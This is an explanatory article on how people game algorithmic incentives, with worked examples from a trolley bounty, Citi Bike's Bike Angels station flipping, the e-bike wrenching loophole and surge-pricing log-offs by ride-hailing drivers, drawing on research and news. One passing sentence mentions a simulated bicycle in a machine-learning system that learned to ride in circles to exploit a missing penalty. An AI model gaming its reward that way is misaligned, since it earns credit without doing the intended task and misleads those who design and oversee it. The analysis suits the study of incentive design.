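# How People Game Incentives Set by Algorithms in Transport, Delivery and Electricity Systems

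## Incentives set by algorithms, and what counts as gaming them

Bike-share companies, ride-hailing and delivery platforms, and electricity suppliers depend on the choices of people they cannot simply tell what to do. Many therefore run an incentive scheme, a rule that turns measurements of a system into payments, points or advice meant to change what people do. A bike-share app may award points for riding a bike from a crowded station to an empty one. Under surge pricing, a ride-hailing app raises the fare, and usually driver pay, when requests exceed the drivers shown as available. An electricity supplier may pay a household for using less than its baseline, an estimate of what the household would have used without the payment. In each case an algorithm calculates the amounts from data and changes them as the data change.

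Gaming an incentive means earning its reward through real actions that do nothing for its purpose. Some people who deal with the same rule every day learn it well enough to do this. Riders in New York, for instance, have filled one bike station with bikes from a neighbouring one, then collected money for moving them back. In *Hacking the "Bike Angels" System for Moving Bikeshares*, Schneier (2024) admires this practice, called station flipping, as a good hack.

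### Why operators pay people instead of directing them

The alternative to paying the public is sending staff, which is expensive even for simple jobs. Collecting and replacing shopping trolleys cost Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain, about $50 million a year, according to Computerworld's *Woolworths traces lost trollies with mobile app* (2011). In response, the company introduced an app that let anyone report a stray trolley's location and be entered in a monthly draw for $1,000.

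Legal status, as well as expense, makes it hard for platforms to direct drivers and couriers, whom they treat as independent contractors free to decide when to work. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) cites the observation that platforms keep some influence over working hours through "a combination of an oversupply of workers and financial incentives". *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in food delivery. Couriers typically log in when they like and have a brief window to accept or refuse each order. The platform tracks their position, delivery times and acceptance rates, forecasts supply and demand in each zone, and may raise the base fee for a few hours where it expects too few couriers. *Understanding Human Intervention in the Platform Economy* (2023), a case study of an independent delivery service,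 describes such incentives as a substitute for control that also lets platforms escape an employer's responsibilities.

Electricity suppliers have even less direct control over how people behave. A supplier can cut off power to a whole street, but it usually cannot delay a single household's dishwasher.

Incentives tied to measured results, and the gaming of them, predate algorithms. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of performance targets in English health care, Bevan and Hood (2006) regard indirect control as necessary for governing any complex system. They describe it as a cycle in which controllers set measurable targets, monitor performance, and reward or penalize the measured results. The schemes in transport and electricity add forecasting and frequent repricing to that cycle.

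### Five steps, and an exploit at each

Suppose a supermarket owns 200 trolleys, each with a radio tag, and offers a bounty for strays. A program runs the scheme in five steps: it measures, estimates, publishes a bounty, waits for people to respond, then checks what they did and pays.

The system counts the tags in the bay by the entrance. That count is the measured state, meaning what the algorithm's data show rather than what is really available. If someone parks thirty trolleys behind the recycling bins, just out of range of the tag readers, none are lost, but the count falls by thirty and the bounty goes up.

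Next the program uses the count and the records of earlier weeks to estimate how many trolleys the store will lack by evening. If collectors spend a month keeping the trolleys they find on Fridays in a garage until Saturday, the records show a shortage every Friday, and the program predicts the same shortage in later weeks, even when nobody is holding trolleys back. In a related case, Soviet planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so a factory director who could easily beat the plan had good reason to beat it only slightly. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect.

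The program then publishes a new price every hour, $1 per trolley if the expected shortfall is small and $4 if it is large. A collector who finds six trolleys at 4:40 and expects the higher rate at 5:00 earns the most by holding them for twenty minutes, when shoppers could have used them.

Then people respond, and the easiest stray to find is one that the finder has just pushed out of the bay. Let *b* be the bounty, *s* the cost in time and trouble of searching for a genuine stray, and *p* the cost of pushing a trolley one way. The two options yield:

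- searching for a genuine stray: *b* − *s* − *p*
- pushing a trolley out and back: *b* − 2*p*

The round trip pays *s* − *p* more than searching, so it pays better whenever pushing a trolley is less trouble than searching for one. This difference doesn't depend on the bounty. If a store responds to disappointing results by raising *b*, the payoff from both options rises equally, and nobody who preferred the round trip has a reason to change. With a bounty of $4, a search cost of $2.50 and a pushing cost of 50 cents, an honest collector clears $1 per trolley and a gamer clears $3.

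The last step is the check. A reader at the gate detects a tag coming in and credits the collector's account, but it cannot detect whether the trolley still has its wheels. The collector therefore earns as much for a bare frame from the canal as for a sound trolley. The frame then sits in the bay, where the next count includes it as available, so a weak check at the end of one round makes the measurement at the start of the next inaccurate.

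These exploits target different parts of the system, so fixing one does not stop the others. Readers with a longer range would detect the trolleys behind the bins but would not fix the problem with the frames. Woolworths' real scheme avoided most of these problems because its reward was so small. A person could push a trolley round the corner and report it, but a ticket in a monthly draw was hardly worth the walk. The company also got less from the scheme, since it still had to fetch the trolley.

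### When gaming is everyone's best choice

Economists call a rule incentive compatible if each person does best by acting as the designer intends. The trolley bounty is not incentive compatible, because gaming it pays $3 and acting as intended pays $1.

If all the collectors in town push trolleys out and back, any one who switched to searching would lose $2 a trolley, so nobody switches. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own, named after the mathematician John Nash. Such an equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and here the store pays $4 each time and recovers nothing.

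A deposit would help. If the store charges anyone who takes a trolley from the bay the same amount that it pays for a return, the round trip earns 4 − 4 − 1 = −$1, while searching still earns $1, and ordinary shoppers get their deposit back. But this works only while the price stays the same. Someone who takes a trolley out when the rate is $1 and brings it back when the rate is $4 makes 4 − 1 − 1 = $2, which is again more than searching earns. A rule can therefore be incentive compatible at every moment and still let people profit by timing their actions around price changes.

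### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The store wants a usable trolley for each shopper who arrives, but it pays when a tag crosses a line. The crossing is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. Better proxies exist, but perfect ones are rare. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* explains that designers have limited time and money for measurement, and that long-run results are known too late to settle a payment due today.

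Paying $4 for a frame without wheels is a specification failure, because the gate correctly follows its written rule but the result differs from what its designer wanted.

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later versions through Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

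Goodhart's law holds to varying degrees. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rewarding an imperfect proxy always creates pressure that pulls it away from the goal, but that the proxy diverges only where nothing in the system counteracts this pressure, and often only partly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of the law from a strong one. In the weak form, pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, as when the store pays for round trips and ends the day with the trolleys it started with. In the strong form, it does harm, as when collectors hide trolleys to raise the bounty and shoppers go without.

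Writers often illustrate the gaming of incentives with a poorly supported story about cobras. In the story, a colonial government in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred them for the money and released them when the payments stopped. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* examines newspapers and government papers from the time. The Madras Presidency did offer a bounty of two annas per venomous snake from 1872. It spent £15,728 in a year, and in May 1873 it halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper report that September mentioned an allegation of breeding but cast doubt on it because wild snakes were so plentiful. In 1887 the Bombay Natural History Society called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". The Friends of Snakes Society, which rescues snakes and dislikes the story, found no record of a breeding operation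 or a prosecution.

The rat bounty in colonial Hanoi is a sounder example. The historian Michael Vann found daily kill totals for 1902 in French colonial archives, including more than 20,000 on one day, and explained them to Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*. The city paid about a penny per rat and accepted tails as proof because officials did not want carcasses piling up at city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails, and then discovered farms outside the city where people were raising rats for the bounty.

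### Response, gaming, fraud and bargaining

A person who searches the canal path and brings back a usable trolley is responding as intended, even if they do it only for the money. A person who pushes a trolley out and back is gaming the bounty, because they do what it pays for without serving its purpose. Faking the act itself is fraud, as when someone copies a tag's signal and plays it to the gate reader while the trolley stays in the canal. Collectors who tell the store that they will bring nothing back until the bounty reaches $5 are bargaining, because they withhold the act openly and address the people who write the rule.

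Bevan and Hood describe a case of gaming in English health care, which a voter raised with Prime Minister Tony Blair during the 2005 election campaign. The government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours of a request. In many places, patients then could not book an appointment more than 48 hours ahead. Nobody falsified a record, but patients who wanted to plan a visit for the following week were worse off. Bevan and Hood call this "hitting the target and missing the point", and they list manipulating data to hide missed targets as a separate outcome.

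"Gaming" in this sense does not imply wrongdoing. John and colleagues put the word in scare quotes because one can equally say that people are responding rationally to incentives.

Some conduct falls on the border between gaming and fraud. Cutting off a rat's tail and letting the animal go is gaming if the city has promised money for tails, but fraud if the claimant must declare the rat dead, so the classification can depend on the wording of the rule. Sigg and colleagues collected 30 cases of what they call algorithmic collective action. In one, delivery drivers in China worked with restaurants to place artificial orders and so qualify for bonuses. This is gaming if the driver delivers real food that nobody wants, but fraud if no food leaves the restaurant.

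Gaming is harder to distinguish from bargaining, because the same act can be either. Drivers who log off together may be striking, or they may be creating a brief shortage so they can log back in at surge prices. Strikers make a demand and benefit when the company knows about it, while an engineered shortage works only if the algorithm treats it as genuine. DoorDash's #DeclineNow campaign fell in between. Drivers publicly urged one another to refuse orders under $7, expecting each refusal to make the app offer the order to the next driver for slightly more. The campaign was as open as a strike, but drivers sought higher pay through the pricing formula rather than an agreement with managers.

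Electricity regulators have had to decide which trading practices count as gaming, with large sums at stake. The tariff of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the state's grid, defined gaming as "taking unfair advantage of the rules" to the detriment of efficiency and consumers, which was broad enough to cover both honest trades and false statements. In June 2003 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ruled on a list of trading practices from 2000 and 2001, and CAISO's *Request for Rehearing and/or Clarification* (2003) contested several of its rulings. In one practice, traders bought back standby services they had sold to the grid. The commission accepted this as legitimate arbitrage (profiting from a price difference between markets), but CAISO wanted it listed as gaming. Other traders had submitted schedules that overstated their customers' demand. The commission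 ruled that this was a violation because the schedules were false, but it imposed no monetary penalty. It observed that the practice, taken alone, seemed to help the grid by offsetting schedules that were too low. CAISO replied that traders had combined these practices, and that practices which looked harmless separately had together driven up prices. On this view, regulators can't classify a practice without knowing what else the trader was doing.

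The law also affects how openly drivers and couriers can bargain. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that gig workers classified as contractors in the United States lack the right to bargain collectively and protection under antitrust law, so it is unclear whether they can legally refuse together to work below a certain price. Quietly adapting their behaviour to the pay formula can then be a safer way to seek more money. However, *The Tip of the Spear* (2026), an Oxford thesis on American rideshare labour policy, reports that recent laws have given collective bargaining rights to hundreds of thousands of Uber and Lyft drivers.

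## Bike-share rewards: points for shortages the riders had made

Members of Citi Bike, New York City's bike-share system, take a bike from one station and return it to a free dock at any other, so a station can run out of bikes or free docks. Commuting causes both shortages. In the morning riders empty the stations in residential areas and fill those near offices, and in the evening they do the reverse. Operators use trucks and vans to move bikes from full stations to empty ones. This work, known as rebalancing, is a large part of their running costs.

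In 2015 researchers at Cornell University proposed rewarding members for doing some of the rebalancing. Motivate, which then ran Citi Bike, could not vary its fares with demand as ride-hailing companies do, because its city partners required it to sell annual passes that made most rides free. But it could offer rewards on top of the pass. In 2016 it launched Bike Angels, which still runs under the current operator, Lyft. Freund, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Analytics and Bikes*, describe the algorithm they designed for it. By their own estimate, Bike Angels came to improve service in New York about as much as motorized rebalancing did, and getting the same effect from vehicles would have cost more than $1 million a year.

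### What one more bike is worth

To decide which trips deserve a reward, the algorithm must assign a value to one more bike at each station. The number of bikes already there is a poor guide. An empty station in an office district at 8 a.m. may not need more bikes, because commuters are about to arrive and will need the empty docks.

Freund and colleagues therefore calculate a user dissatisfaction function, the expected number of people who will find no bike or no free dock at a station over a coming period, given how many docks it has and how many bikes it holds now. For rebalancing decisions, the period usually runs 9 to 15 hours ahead. The forecast is based on past trips, with a correction for people missing from the records, such as those who find an empty station and walk away.

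A hypothetical station with three docks shows how the function works. On three mornings out of four, two people come to rent bikes, then one comes to return a bike, then another comes to rent one. On the other mornings, two people come to return bikes, then one comes to rent a bike, then another comes to return one. Anyone who finds no bike to rent or no empty dock to return one to leaves the station.

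| Bikes at the start | Failures on a renting morning (3 in 4) | Failures on a returning morning (1 in 4) | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

The first bike added to this station prevents 0.75 of a failure on average, and the second prevents 0.5. The third adds 0.25 of a failure because it occupies a dock that somebody may want, so two bikes is the best number to start with. Freund and colleagues prove that one bike always changes the average number of failures by at most 1 in either direction. They also prove that the curve is convex, so each added bike is worth no more than the one before. An extra bike hardly matters near the best number, but it matters a great deal at an empty station that expects many renters.

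The function simplifies the calculation by treating each station separately and assuming that a person who finds no bike gives up instead of trying the next station.

### From fixed labels to fifteen-minute scores

The first version of Bike Angels awarded points on a fixed schedule instead of using live data. For each rush period, Motivate labelled every station as "rent" (too many bikes), "return" (too few) or neutral. A trip from a rent station to a neutral one, or from a neutral station to a return one, earned points. A trip from a rent station to a return station earned double. The labels were the same every weekday, so the same commute always earned the same points and members could plan around them.

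The drawback was that riding patterns differ from day to day. When Freund and colleagues calculated how much each rewarded rental or return had changed the dissatisfaction function, they found that most had helped, but a sizeable share had made no difference or made it worse. Using the same records, they found that relabelling every 15 minutes would have rewarded exactly the right rentals and returns, and relabelling every 60 minutes would still have kept more than 97.5% of the efficiency. Motivate had switched to live data in the summer of 2017. A 2018 Cornell University press release gives the interval between updates as 30 minutes, and by the time of the 2019 paper it was 15.

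The calculation could not show how riders would react to the new labels, because it used trips that people had taken under the old ones. Under the old, fixed labels, emptying a station did not change what anyone earned there, so riders had no reason to try it for points and the records contained no attempts. Under the new labels, which depended on where the bikes were, riders could change the scores by moving bikes. The figures of 100% and 97.5% describe how well the labels fit riders who take the scores as given.

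Riders could also game fixed labels. A rider could earn double points by taking a bike from a rent station to a return station, then ride it straight back and repeat the loop. But the return trip earned nothing, and each loop earned the same small number of points however many people joined in.

Some newer designs model how users respond to incentives. In *Incentive-based Fleet Rebalancing in Vehicle-Sharing Systems via Equilibrium-Constrained Optimal Control*, Tihanyi and Belgioioso (2026) use fare discounts to steer people towards other pick-up points. They treat users' choices as a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's best option depends on which vehicles the others leave available. In a case study with bike-share data from Helsinki, their scheme cut the number of users who gave up on the service by up to 99% compared with no incentives. However, their model covers people's decisions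 about where to start a trip, not decisions to empty a station to raise its score.

### Broadway and 53rd Street

By 2024 each end of a trip could earn up to 4 points, as Maag (2024) reported in the New York Times article *The Hustlers Who Make $6,000 a Month by Gaming Citi Bikes*. Taking a bike from a completely full station earned as many as 4, and docking it at an empty one as many as 4 more. Members who moved at least four bikes within 24 hours had their points tripled, a bonus known as a streak. Lyft paid 20 cents a point, so the most that one trip could earn was:

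(4 + 4) × 3 × $0.20 = $4.80

At 10 a.m. on a Tuesday in August 2024, seven riders gathered at the station at Broadway and 53rd Street in Manhattan. Each took a bike, rode it one block east to Seventh Avenue, docked it, ran back and took another. By 10:14 the Broadway station was empty and the one on Seventh Avenue was full. At 10:15 the scores changed, and the app offered $4.80 for every bike returned to Broadway. The riders began bringing the bikes back.

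Maag's figure of $6,000 a month assumes ideal conditions and a lot of work. At the maximum of $4.80 a trip, it takes 1,250 trips, or about 42 a day with no days off. Mark Epperson, an actor in the group, told Maag that the practice had helped pay the rent for three years. In Fox 5 NY's *Lyft cracking down on Citi Bike riders cashing in big*, Epperson reported making $1,000 to $2,000 a month over the summer, or about 210 to 420 top-paid trips a month, and said that some others made $7,000 or $8,000. No published account records confirm the higher sums.

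Station flipping was also rare. Tens of thousands of people in New York take part in Bike Angels, but Jordan Levine, a Lyft spokesman, told Maag that fewer than 10 riders had flipped stations. Epperson described 10 to 15 riders who turned up at the same stations, though not all of their rides were flips. On many mornings, according to Epperson, the area really did need bikes moved from Sixth Avenue towards Broadway.

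David Shmoys, who led the Cornell team that designed the rewards, said they "never imagined anyone getting really obsessed." Several riders told Maag that Lyft had known about flipping since before the Covid pandemic and tolerated it. In July 2024, complaints spread on an online message board, mostly that flipping could leave ordinary members with an empty or full station for no good reason. In late August, Lyft warned the riders by email that they could be removed from the scheme if they kept flipping.

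At first the warning worked. A few days later, six former flippers returned to Broadway, but they rode to Times Square, Columbus Circle and the river instead of making the one-block round trip. Then one Wednesday in September, people watching an independent online map of the stations saw the old pattern again. At 10 a.m. the Broadway station held 77 bikes, and four minutes later 22 of them had gone. Thirty-one bikes appeared at the Seventh Avenue station. For three hours dozens of docks switched between empty and full, although neither station emptied completely. The map did not show who was moving the bikes.

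### Why a round trip should earn nothing

The dissatisfaction function itself does not reward flipping. Let *D* be the expected number of failures across all stations, and suppose that Lyft paid *r* dollars for each failure that a trip prevents and charged *r* dollars for each one that it causes. A trip would then earn

*r* × (*D* before the trip − *D* after the trip).

Over a series of trips, the value of *D* after one trip is the value before the next, so the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added up. If the forecast stays the same, the total is *r* × (*D* at the start − *D* at the end). This is zero when every station ends with as many bikes as it had at the start, regardless of the order of the trips or the number of stations. Some members of a crew might gain at the expense of others, but together they would earn nothing.

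An example with two copies of the three-dock station, West and East, shows how the real scheme differs from this. The stations have three bikes in total, and the rate is $1 per failure prevented.

| Bikes at West | Bikes at East | Expected failures at both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose that West starts out empty. A crew brings over all three bikes from East, one at a time, and later takes all three back. The first bike to arrive at West is worth $1, because it cuts the expected failures from 2 to 1. The second is worth nothing. The third does $1 of harm, because it leaves East empty. The values on the way back are the same. What the crew earns for the six trips depends on the payment rule:

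| Payment rule | Earnings for three bikes over and three back |
|---|---|
| Each trip earns or costs its current value | $0 |
| Current values, but harmful trips cost nothing | $2 |
| Values frozen until all three bikes have crossed | $6 |
| Frozen values, tripled by a streak | $18 |

Bike Angels has never charged for harmful trips. Lyft's *Earning points with Bike Angels*, which sets out the scoring for its San Francisco system, gives zero points to a ride that starts at a station short of bikes or ends at one with too many. In the example, the crew keeps the $1 for the helpful bike in each direction and pays nothing for the harmful one. A similar missing penalty explains why a simulated bicycle, a machine-learning case discussed later, learned to ride in circles. Motivate had a good commercial reason not to charge. It had sold its members free rides, and many of them dock at a crowded station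 near the office every morning. Charging them for that would have driven them away.

Frozen scores raise the profit from $2 to $6. If West is empty when the scores update, the offer for bringing a bike there is $1, and it stays at $1 for the second and third bikes even though the second is useless and the third harmful. By the next update West is full and East is empty, so the offer reverses and the crew collects another $3 for moving the bikes back. In general, if the bikes in one crossing are worth *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on up to *v*ₙ, the scheme pays *n* × *v*₁ instead of their sum. Because each bike is worth less than the one before, the overpayment is zero for a single bike and grows with the number moved between updates. This is why a fast team could make so much more from flipping than one person walking back and forth, and why the crew at Broadway finished emptying the station at 10:14.

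Charging for harmful trips would not by itself have stopped the riders. Once the two stations were alternating between full and empty, every ride in either direction had a positive score when it started, so no ride would have been charged as harmful. Lyft would also have had to keep the scores current.

Streaks only multiply the gains from an existing loophole. If they tripled the points deducted as well as the points awarded, a round trip at current values would still earn nothing. Streaks did add one penalty. According to the Bike Angels community's *Guide to streaks* (2024), a single ride that takes a bike from a station in need, or leaves one where there are too many, ends the streak, while a neutral ride does not. To rebuild it, a rider makes one trip at the ordinary rate and three at double before returning to triple. On trips with the top score, the rider loses 16 points on the first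 and 8 on each of the next three, for a total of 40 points, or $8. The loss is the same for one harmful ride as for ten in a row, and flipping two bikes more than makes up for it. Flippers could often avoid the loss by starting while the scores were neutral, because the scores stayed neutral until the next update no matter how many bikes had been taken.

The zero result does not always hold, even at current, signed values, because demand forecasts change during the day. A bike that leaves a station at 8 a.m. and comes back at 5 p.m. can earn a reward both ways. Usually it should, because the station needed docks in the morning and bikes in the evening. But if the algorithm learned demand from records that included flippers' own rides, it could count a hundred fake departures from Broadway every Tuesday as a hundred commuters. A net reward of zero is also slightly too high for a flipper, because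 anyone who came to the empty station in the meantime still went without a bike.

### Faster, slower or wider scores

What follows is reasoning from the example and not the result of a trial with riders.

Updating the scores after every ride would end the overpayment from frozen values. In the example, the crew's earnings would drop from $6 to $2, which it would still make because harmful trips carry no penalty. The third bike in each direction would also show up as harmful and break the streak. But honest riders would be worse off because, as Freund and colleagues point out, they would have to choose a destination without knowing whether returning the bike there will earn anything. A score worth 4 points at the start of a twenty-minute ride may be gone by the end. Lyft can protect these riders by guaranteeing the score shown when they unlock the bike, but that freezes the score again for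 the length of the ride. A one-block ride takes only a minute or so, which leaves a crew little time to exploit the frozen score.

Slower updates limit how often flippers can collect rewards, while the number of docks at a station limits how much they can earn from each reversal. Returning 77 bikes at the top rate would pay about $370, which a crew could in theory collect four times an hour with 15-minute scores but only once with hourly ones. On past trips, the change would have reduced efficiency by less than 2.5%. But a crew could get around this limit by rotating among four pairs of stations. An hour is also long enough for one person to empty a small station, and the offer would stay at the top rate long after honest riders had fixed a real shortage.

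A commenter on Schneier's post suggested changing the scores at random times. This would disrupt the crew's timing, because an update might come when the station was only half empty. But the app shows riders new scores as soon as they appear, so a crew could still keep the station empty, wait for a high offer and then work as fast as possible until the offer changed.

Another commenter proposed a lower reward for an empty station when there is a full one close by, which addresses the cause more directly. The dissatisfaction function counts a person who finds no bike at Broadway as lost, even though there were dozens a block away on Seventh Avenue. If the algorithm treated neighbouring stations partly as one, moving bikes between them would change little and earn few points, however quickly the algorithm updated. Flippers would need stations farther apart and would spend more of their time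 travelling. The drawback is that honest riders would also earn less for evening out bikes within a neighbourhood, even though a member who is late for work does mind walking a block.

### What Lyft changed, and the rules in 2026

Lyft seems to have made its scores respond more slowly to changes at a station without changing how often it updates them. In his account of collecting points, *My Grueling Quest To Buy A Switch 2 By Riding Citi Bikes*, the journalist Chris Person (2026) reports that station scores now have a weighted "memory". They depend on how many bikes a station has usually held as well as how many are there now. A station that a crew has just emptied would then score as only somewhat short of bikes. Person also noticed that some stations tend to score high or low however many bikes they hold, so Lyft gave up some of the accuracy for which Motivate had adopted live scores.

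Lyft also made points less valuable. Before Maag's article, 1,000 points were worth $200 in cash. Person received a $150 gift card for the same number. The 25% cut applied to everyone, including people who had never flipped a station. As with the trolley bounty, changing the rate does not favour honest work over gaming. A cut can make flipping not worth the effort, but it can do the same to honest riding. Person thought the cut was unnecessary because the warnings and the new scores had already dealt with the problem.

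Lyft made the most direct change in its *Bike Angels Terms & Conditions* (2024), which took their present form that November. They forbid moving bikes between stations, alone or with others, in a way that raises the points on offer. They also forbid "chained" rides, in which each ride starts where the last one ended, if these earn more than a single ride with the same net effect. This second clause is close to a contractual version of the zero-sum rule. A bike that leaves a station and comes back has no net effect, so on a literal reading the loop should earn nothing. Lyft can cancel points, cap earnings, or close the accounts of people who break the terms. It can also take back points that came from "unintended exploitation of the algorithm".

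The terms leave it unclear whether some ordinary habits are allowed. Person advises riders to stop at a neutral station on the way from a full one to an empty one, because this counts as two rides towards a streak. The stop can therefore earn more than the direct trip, which is what the clause on chained rides forbids. Lyft's own advice is also hard to reconcile with the clause. Its San Francisco page, *Bike Angels*, suggests finding trips that loop back to the start and "keep earning points". A rider could do this within the rules by walking between some of the stations, but the page does not mention this.

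Riders have also received conflicting accounts of when the points for a ride are set. Under the terms, riders earn the points shown when the ride begins. But in *When are drop off points calculated, pick up or drop off?*, a member posting as Hersh quoted a reply from Citi Bike support saying that the points at docking count. Hersh had been losing points and streaks almost daily when a station's status changed during the ride.

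The scheme's basic rules were otherwise much the same in 2026. According to a copy of Citi Bike's help page from May 2026, scores still change every 15 minutes, starting on the hour, and trips that worsen shortages earn no points. Streaks still double and then triple the score. Ten points buy ten minutes on an electric bike or $1.50 of Lyft credit, and 20 points extend a membership by a week, according to Citi Bike's *Rewards*. In December 2025 that page also advertised gift cards of up to $200 for up to 1,000 points, which does not match the $150 cards that Person got for 3,000 points that month.

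Riders can still collect points on very short trips. Person looked for two stations a block apart with opposite scores, rode a bike from one to the other and walked back. At triple points, a typical run earned 6 points, or 90 cents, less than a fifth of the flippers' best earnings per ride. This is milder than flipping because Person did not create the imbalance. But moving a bike one block helps few people, and the scheme pays for it without accounting for the fact that people can walk that far. The walk back took longer than the ride, so Person eventually carried a folding electric scooter for the return trip. Midtown Manhattan, where the flippers had worked, was by then reportedly unreliable for points.

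High earnings never depended on flipping alone. The rider at the top of the leaderboard, known only as NS143, collected 19,394 points in the first 18 days of September 2024, after Lyft's warning. Those points were worth almost $3,900 at the old rate, and a full month at that pace would have earned about $6,500. In the spring of 2026, the television producer Peter Van Pelt spent 30 days trying to take first place. In *I Tried to Dethrone New York City's Greatest Citi Bike Angel*, Van Pelt (2026) says he rode for 15 hours on the first day and finished it more than 100 points behind NS143.

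### The free e-bike rule

Citi Bike had another rule that rewarded people for a shortage, this time without points. Members pay by the minute for electric bikes, while rides of up to 45 minutes on ordinary bikes come with the membership. Until 2023, a member who found only electric bikes at a station could take one for free. Members who couldn't get an ordinary bike therefore got a kind that most people liked better. The operator said that in 2019 each electric bike was used for three times as many trips a day as an ordinary one.

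Members could exploit the way the system counted ordinary bikes. Each dock has a wrench button that reports the bike as needing repair and takes it out of service. If one ordinary bike was left among the electric ones, a member could press its button and then ride off on an electric bike without paying. Streetsblog NYC's *Say Good-Bye to the 'Free' Citi Bike E-Bike Loophole* reported that riders on Reddit suspected others of doing this. Reporting a working bike as broken is closer to fraud than to gaming in the sense used here, but it changes the count of available bikes in the same way as riding the bike away.

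Lyft said that the availability of ordinary bikes fell from 90% to 50% in May 2023 because of "wrenching". The drop does not establish why people pressed the button. Some may have been reporting real faults, while others may have wanted to keep a bike for themselves or make mischief. Riders guessed that the wrenching was linked to free electric rides, but Lyft did not give this as its reason for changing the rule.

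Under the new rule, a member at a station with only electric bikes could choose how much help the motor gave on the newer models. With low assistance, which Lyft said felt like riding an ordinary bike, the member paid the ordinary-bike price. Full assistance cost the usual 17 cents a minute. Older electric bikes stayed free when no ordinary bikes were available, so the change only partly closed the loophole. The City of New York (2023) included the choice in an agreement with Lyft that November, along with a promise that members would never have to pay extra when only electric bikes were left.

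The new rule removes most of the gain from a false report because it gives members only about what they lost. A rider who wants an ordinary bike gains nothing by making the last one unavailable, and a rider who wants a fast bike has to pay for it either way. Bike Angels can't use this rule because it has to pay people more than a trip is worth to them, or they won't go out of their way to make it.

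If the old rule had survived, rising prices would have made a false report more tempting. In November 2026 members were paying 27 cents a minute for an electric bike, or $12.15 for 45 minutes, with a cap of $5.40 on trips into or out of Manhattan, according to *NYC Citi Bike rides to be capped at $3.65 for members* (Nessen, 2026). From 19 January 2027, under a new agreement between the city and Lyft, members will pay at most $3.65 for an electric ride of up to 45 minutes.

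## Surge pricing: drivers who log off together to raise the fare

Ride-hailing drivers can create a shortage by tapping their phones, whereas station flippers have to move dozens of bikes. When drivers go offline, the app stops counting them as available, even if they are still parked nearby. If enough drivers do this at once, the app raises the fare to attract more drivers.

### How a log-off raises the fare

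*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) divides an Uber fare into a base cost, which depends on the trip's length and duration, and a surge fee, which depends on how many people want rides and how many drivers are available. At the rates the paper lists for June 2019, a five-mile, 15-minute ride from Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, D.C., had a base cost of $15.71.

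Uber does not publish its surge formula, so the researchers use a simple substitute. If *D* people request rides and a smaller number of drivers, *S*, are online, the surge fee is

maximum surge × (*D* − *S*) / *D*.

If there are at least as many drivers as requests, the surge fee is zero.

Suppose that 40 people request rides, 30 drivers are online and the maximum surge fee is $10. A quarter of the requests have no driver, so the fee is a quarter of the maximum, or $2.50. If 20 of the drivers switch off their apps, the algorithm counts only 10 drivers for the 40 requests and raises the fee to $7.50, although all 30 drivers are still there.

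A platform raises the fare so that some riders will wait and drivers will come from elsewhere. When drivers have logged off on purpose, the higher fare brings them back, but they earn extra for ending a shortage they created.

The trick also depends on a delay, because drivers would gain nothing if the fare dropped as soon as they returned. Schröder and colleagues assume that a returning driver can accept a customer at the high fare before the algorithm reacts, much as flippers could collect points based on an outdated score. Yu, Ma and Wierman (2022) explain in *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* that platforms accept some delay because riders dislike erratic prices and because a driver who sets off for a busy area needs the higher fare to last until they get there.

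### The car park at Reagan National

In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that 120 to 150 drivers gathered every night in the car park outside Reagan National airport, sometimes for hours, to wait for the evening rush (*Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*). Several times a night they all switched off their Uber and Lyft apps for a minute or two, then switched them on again when the fare was high enough.

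One driver said the group knew when the planes landed and turned off their apps five minutes before. The driver said the surges that followed were "$10, $12, sometimes $19" (Youn and Theodorou, 2019, *Lyft says drivers tampering with surge pricing could be booted*). A $19 surge would more than double the fare for the five-mile ride above. The drivers said they did it because their pay no longer covered their expenses, and that Uber was keeping 35% to 40% of the fare.

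Lyft replied that such behaviour broke its rules and that drivers could lose their accounts for it. Uber said the practice was neither widespread nor permitted and that it had technical safeguards against it. In a statement quoted by Business Insider, Uber said it had "taken steps to address this fraudulent behavior". By the distinction drawn earlier, the drivers gamed the fare but did not commit fraud, because they really did go offline. A month after the first report, Digital Trends' *Uber drivers reportedly triggering higher fares through Surge Club* reported that drivers had confirmed the practice in other parts of the country.

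IBTimes UK's *Uber conspiracy* describes earlier research by academics at Warwick Business School and New York University, who interviewed drivers in London and New York and read more than 1,000 posts on a drivers' forum. "Guys, stay logged off until surge," one London driver wrote. Another warned that Uber would find out. Lior Zalmanson, who studied drivers in 2016 and 2017, told Youn and Theodorou that some had tried to create shortages by avoiding an area instead of logging off. The forum posts show that drivers proposed logging off together, but not that enough of them did so to raise the fare.

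### A game between two drivers

A driver who logs off risks losing a customer to a driver who stays online. Schröder and colleagues analyse this risk with a game between two drivers who share between one and two customers on average. Each driver decides whether to stay online or log off briefly.

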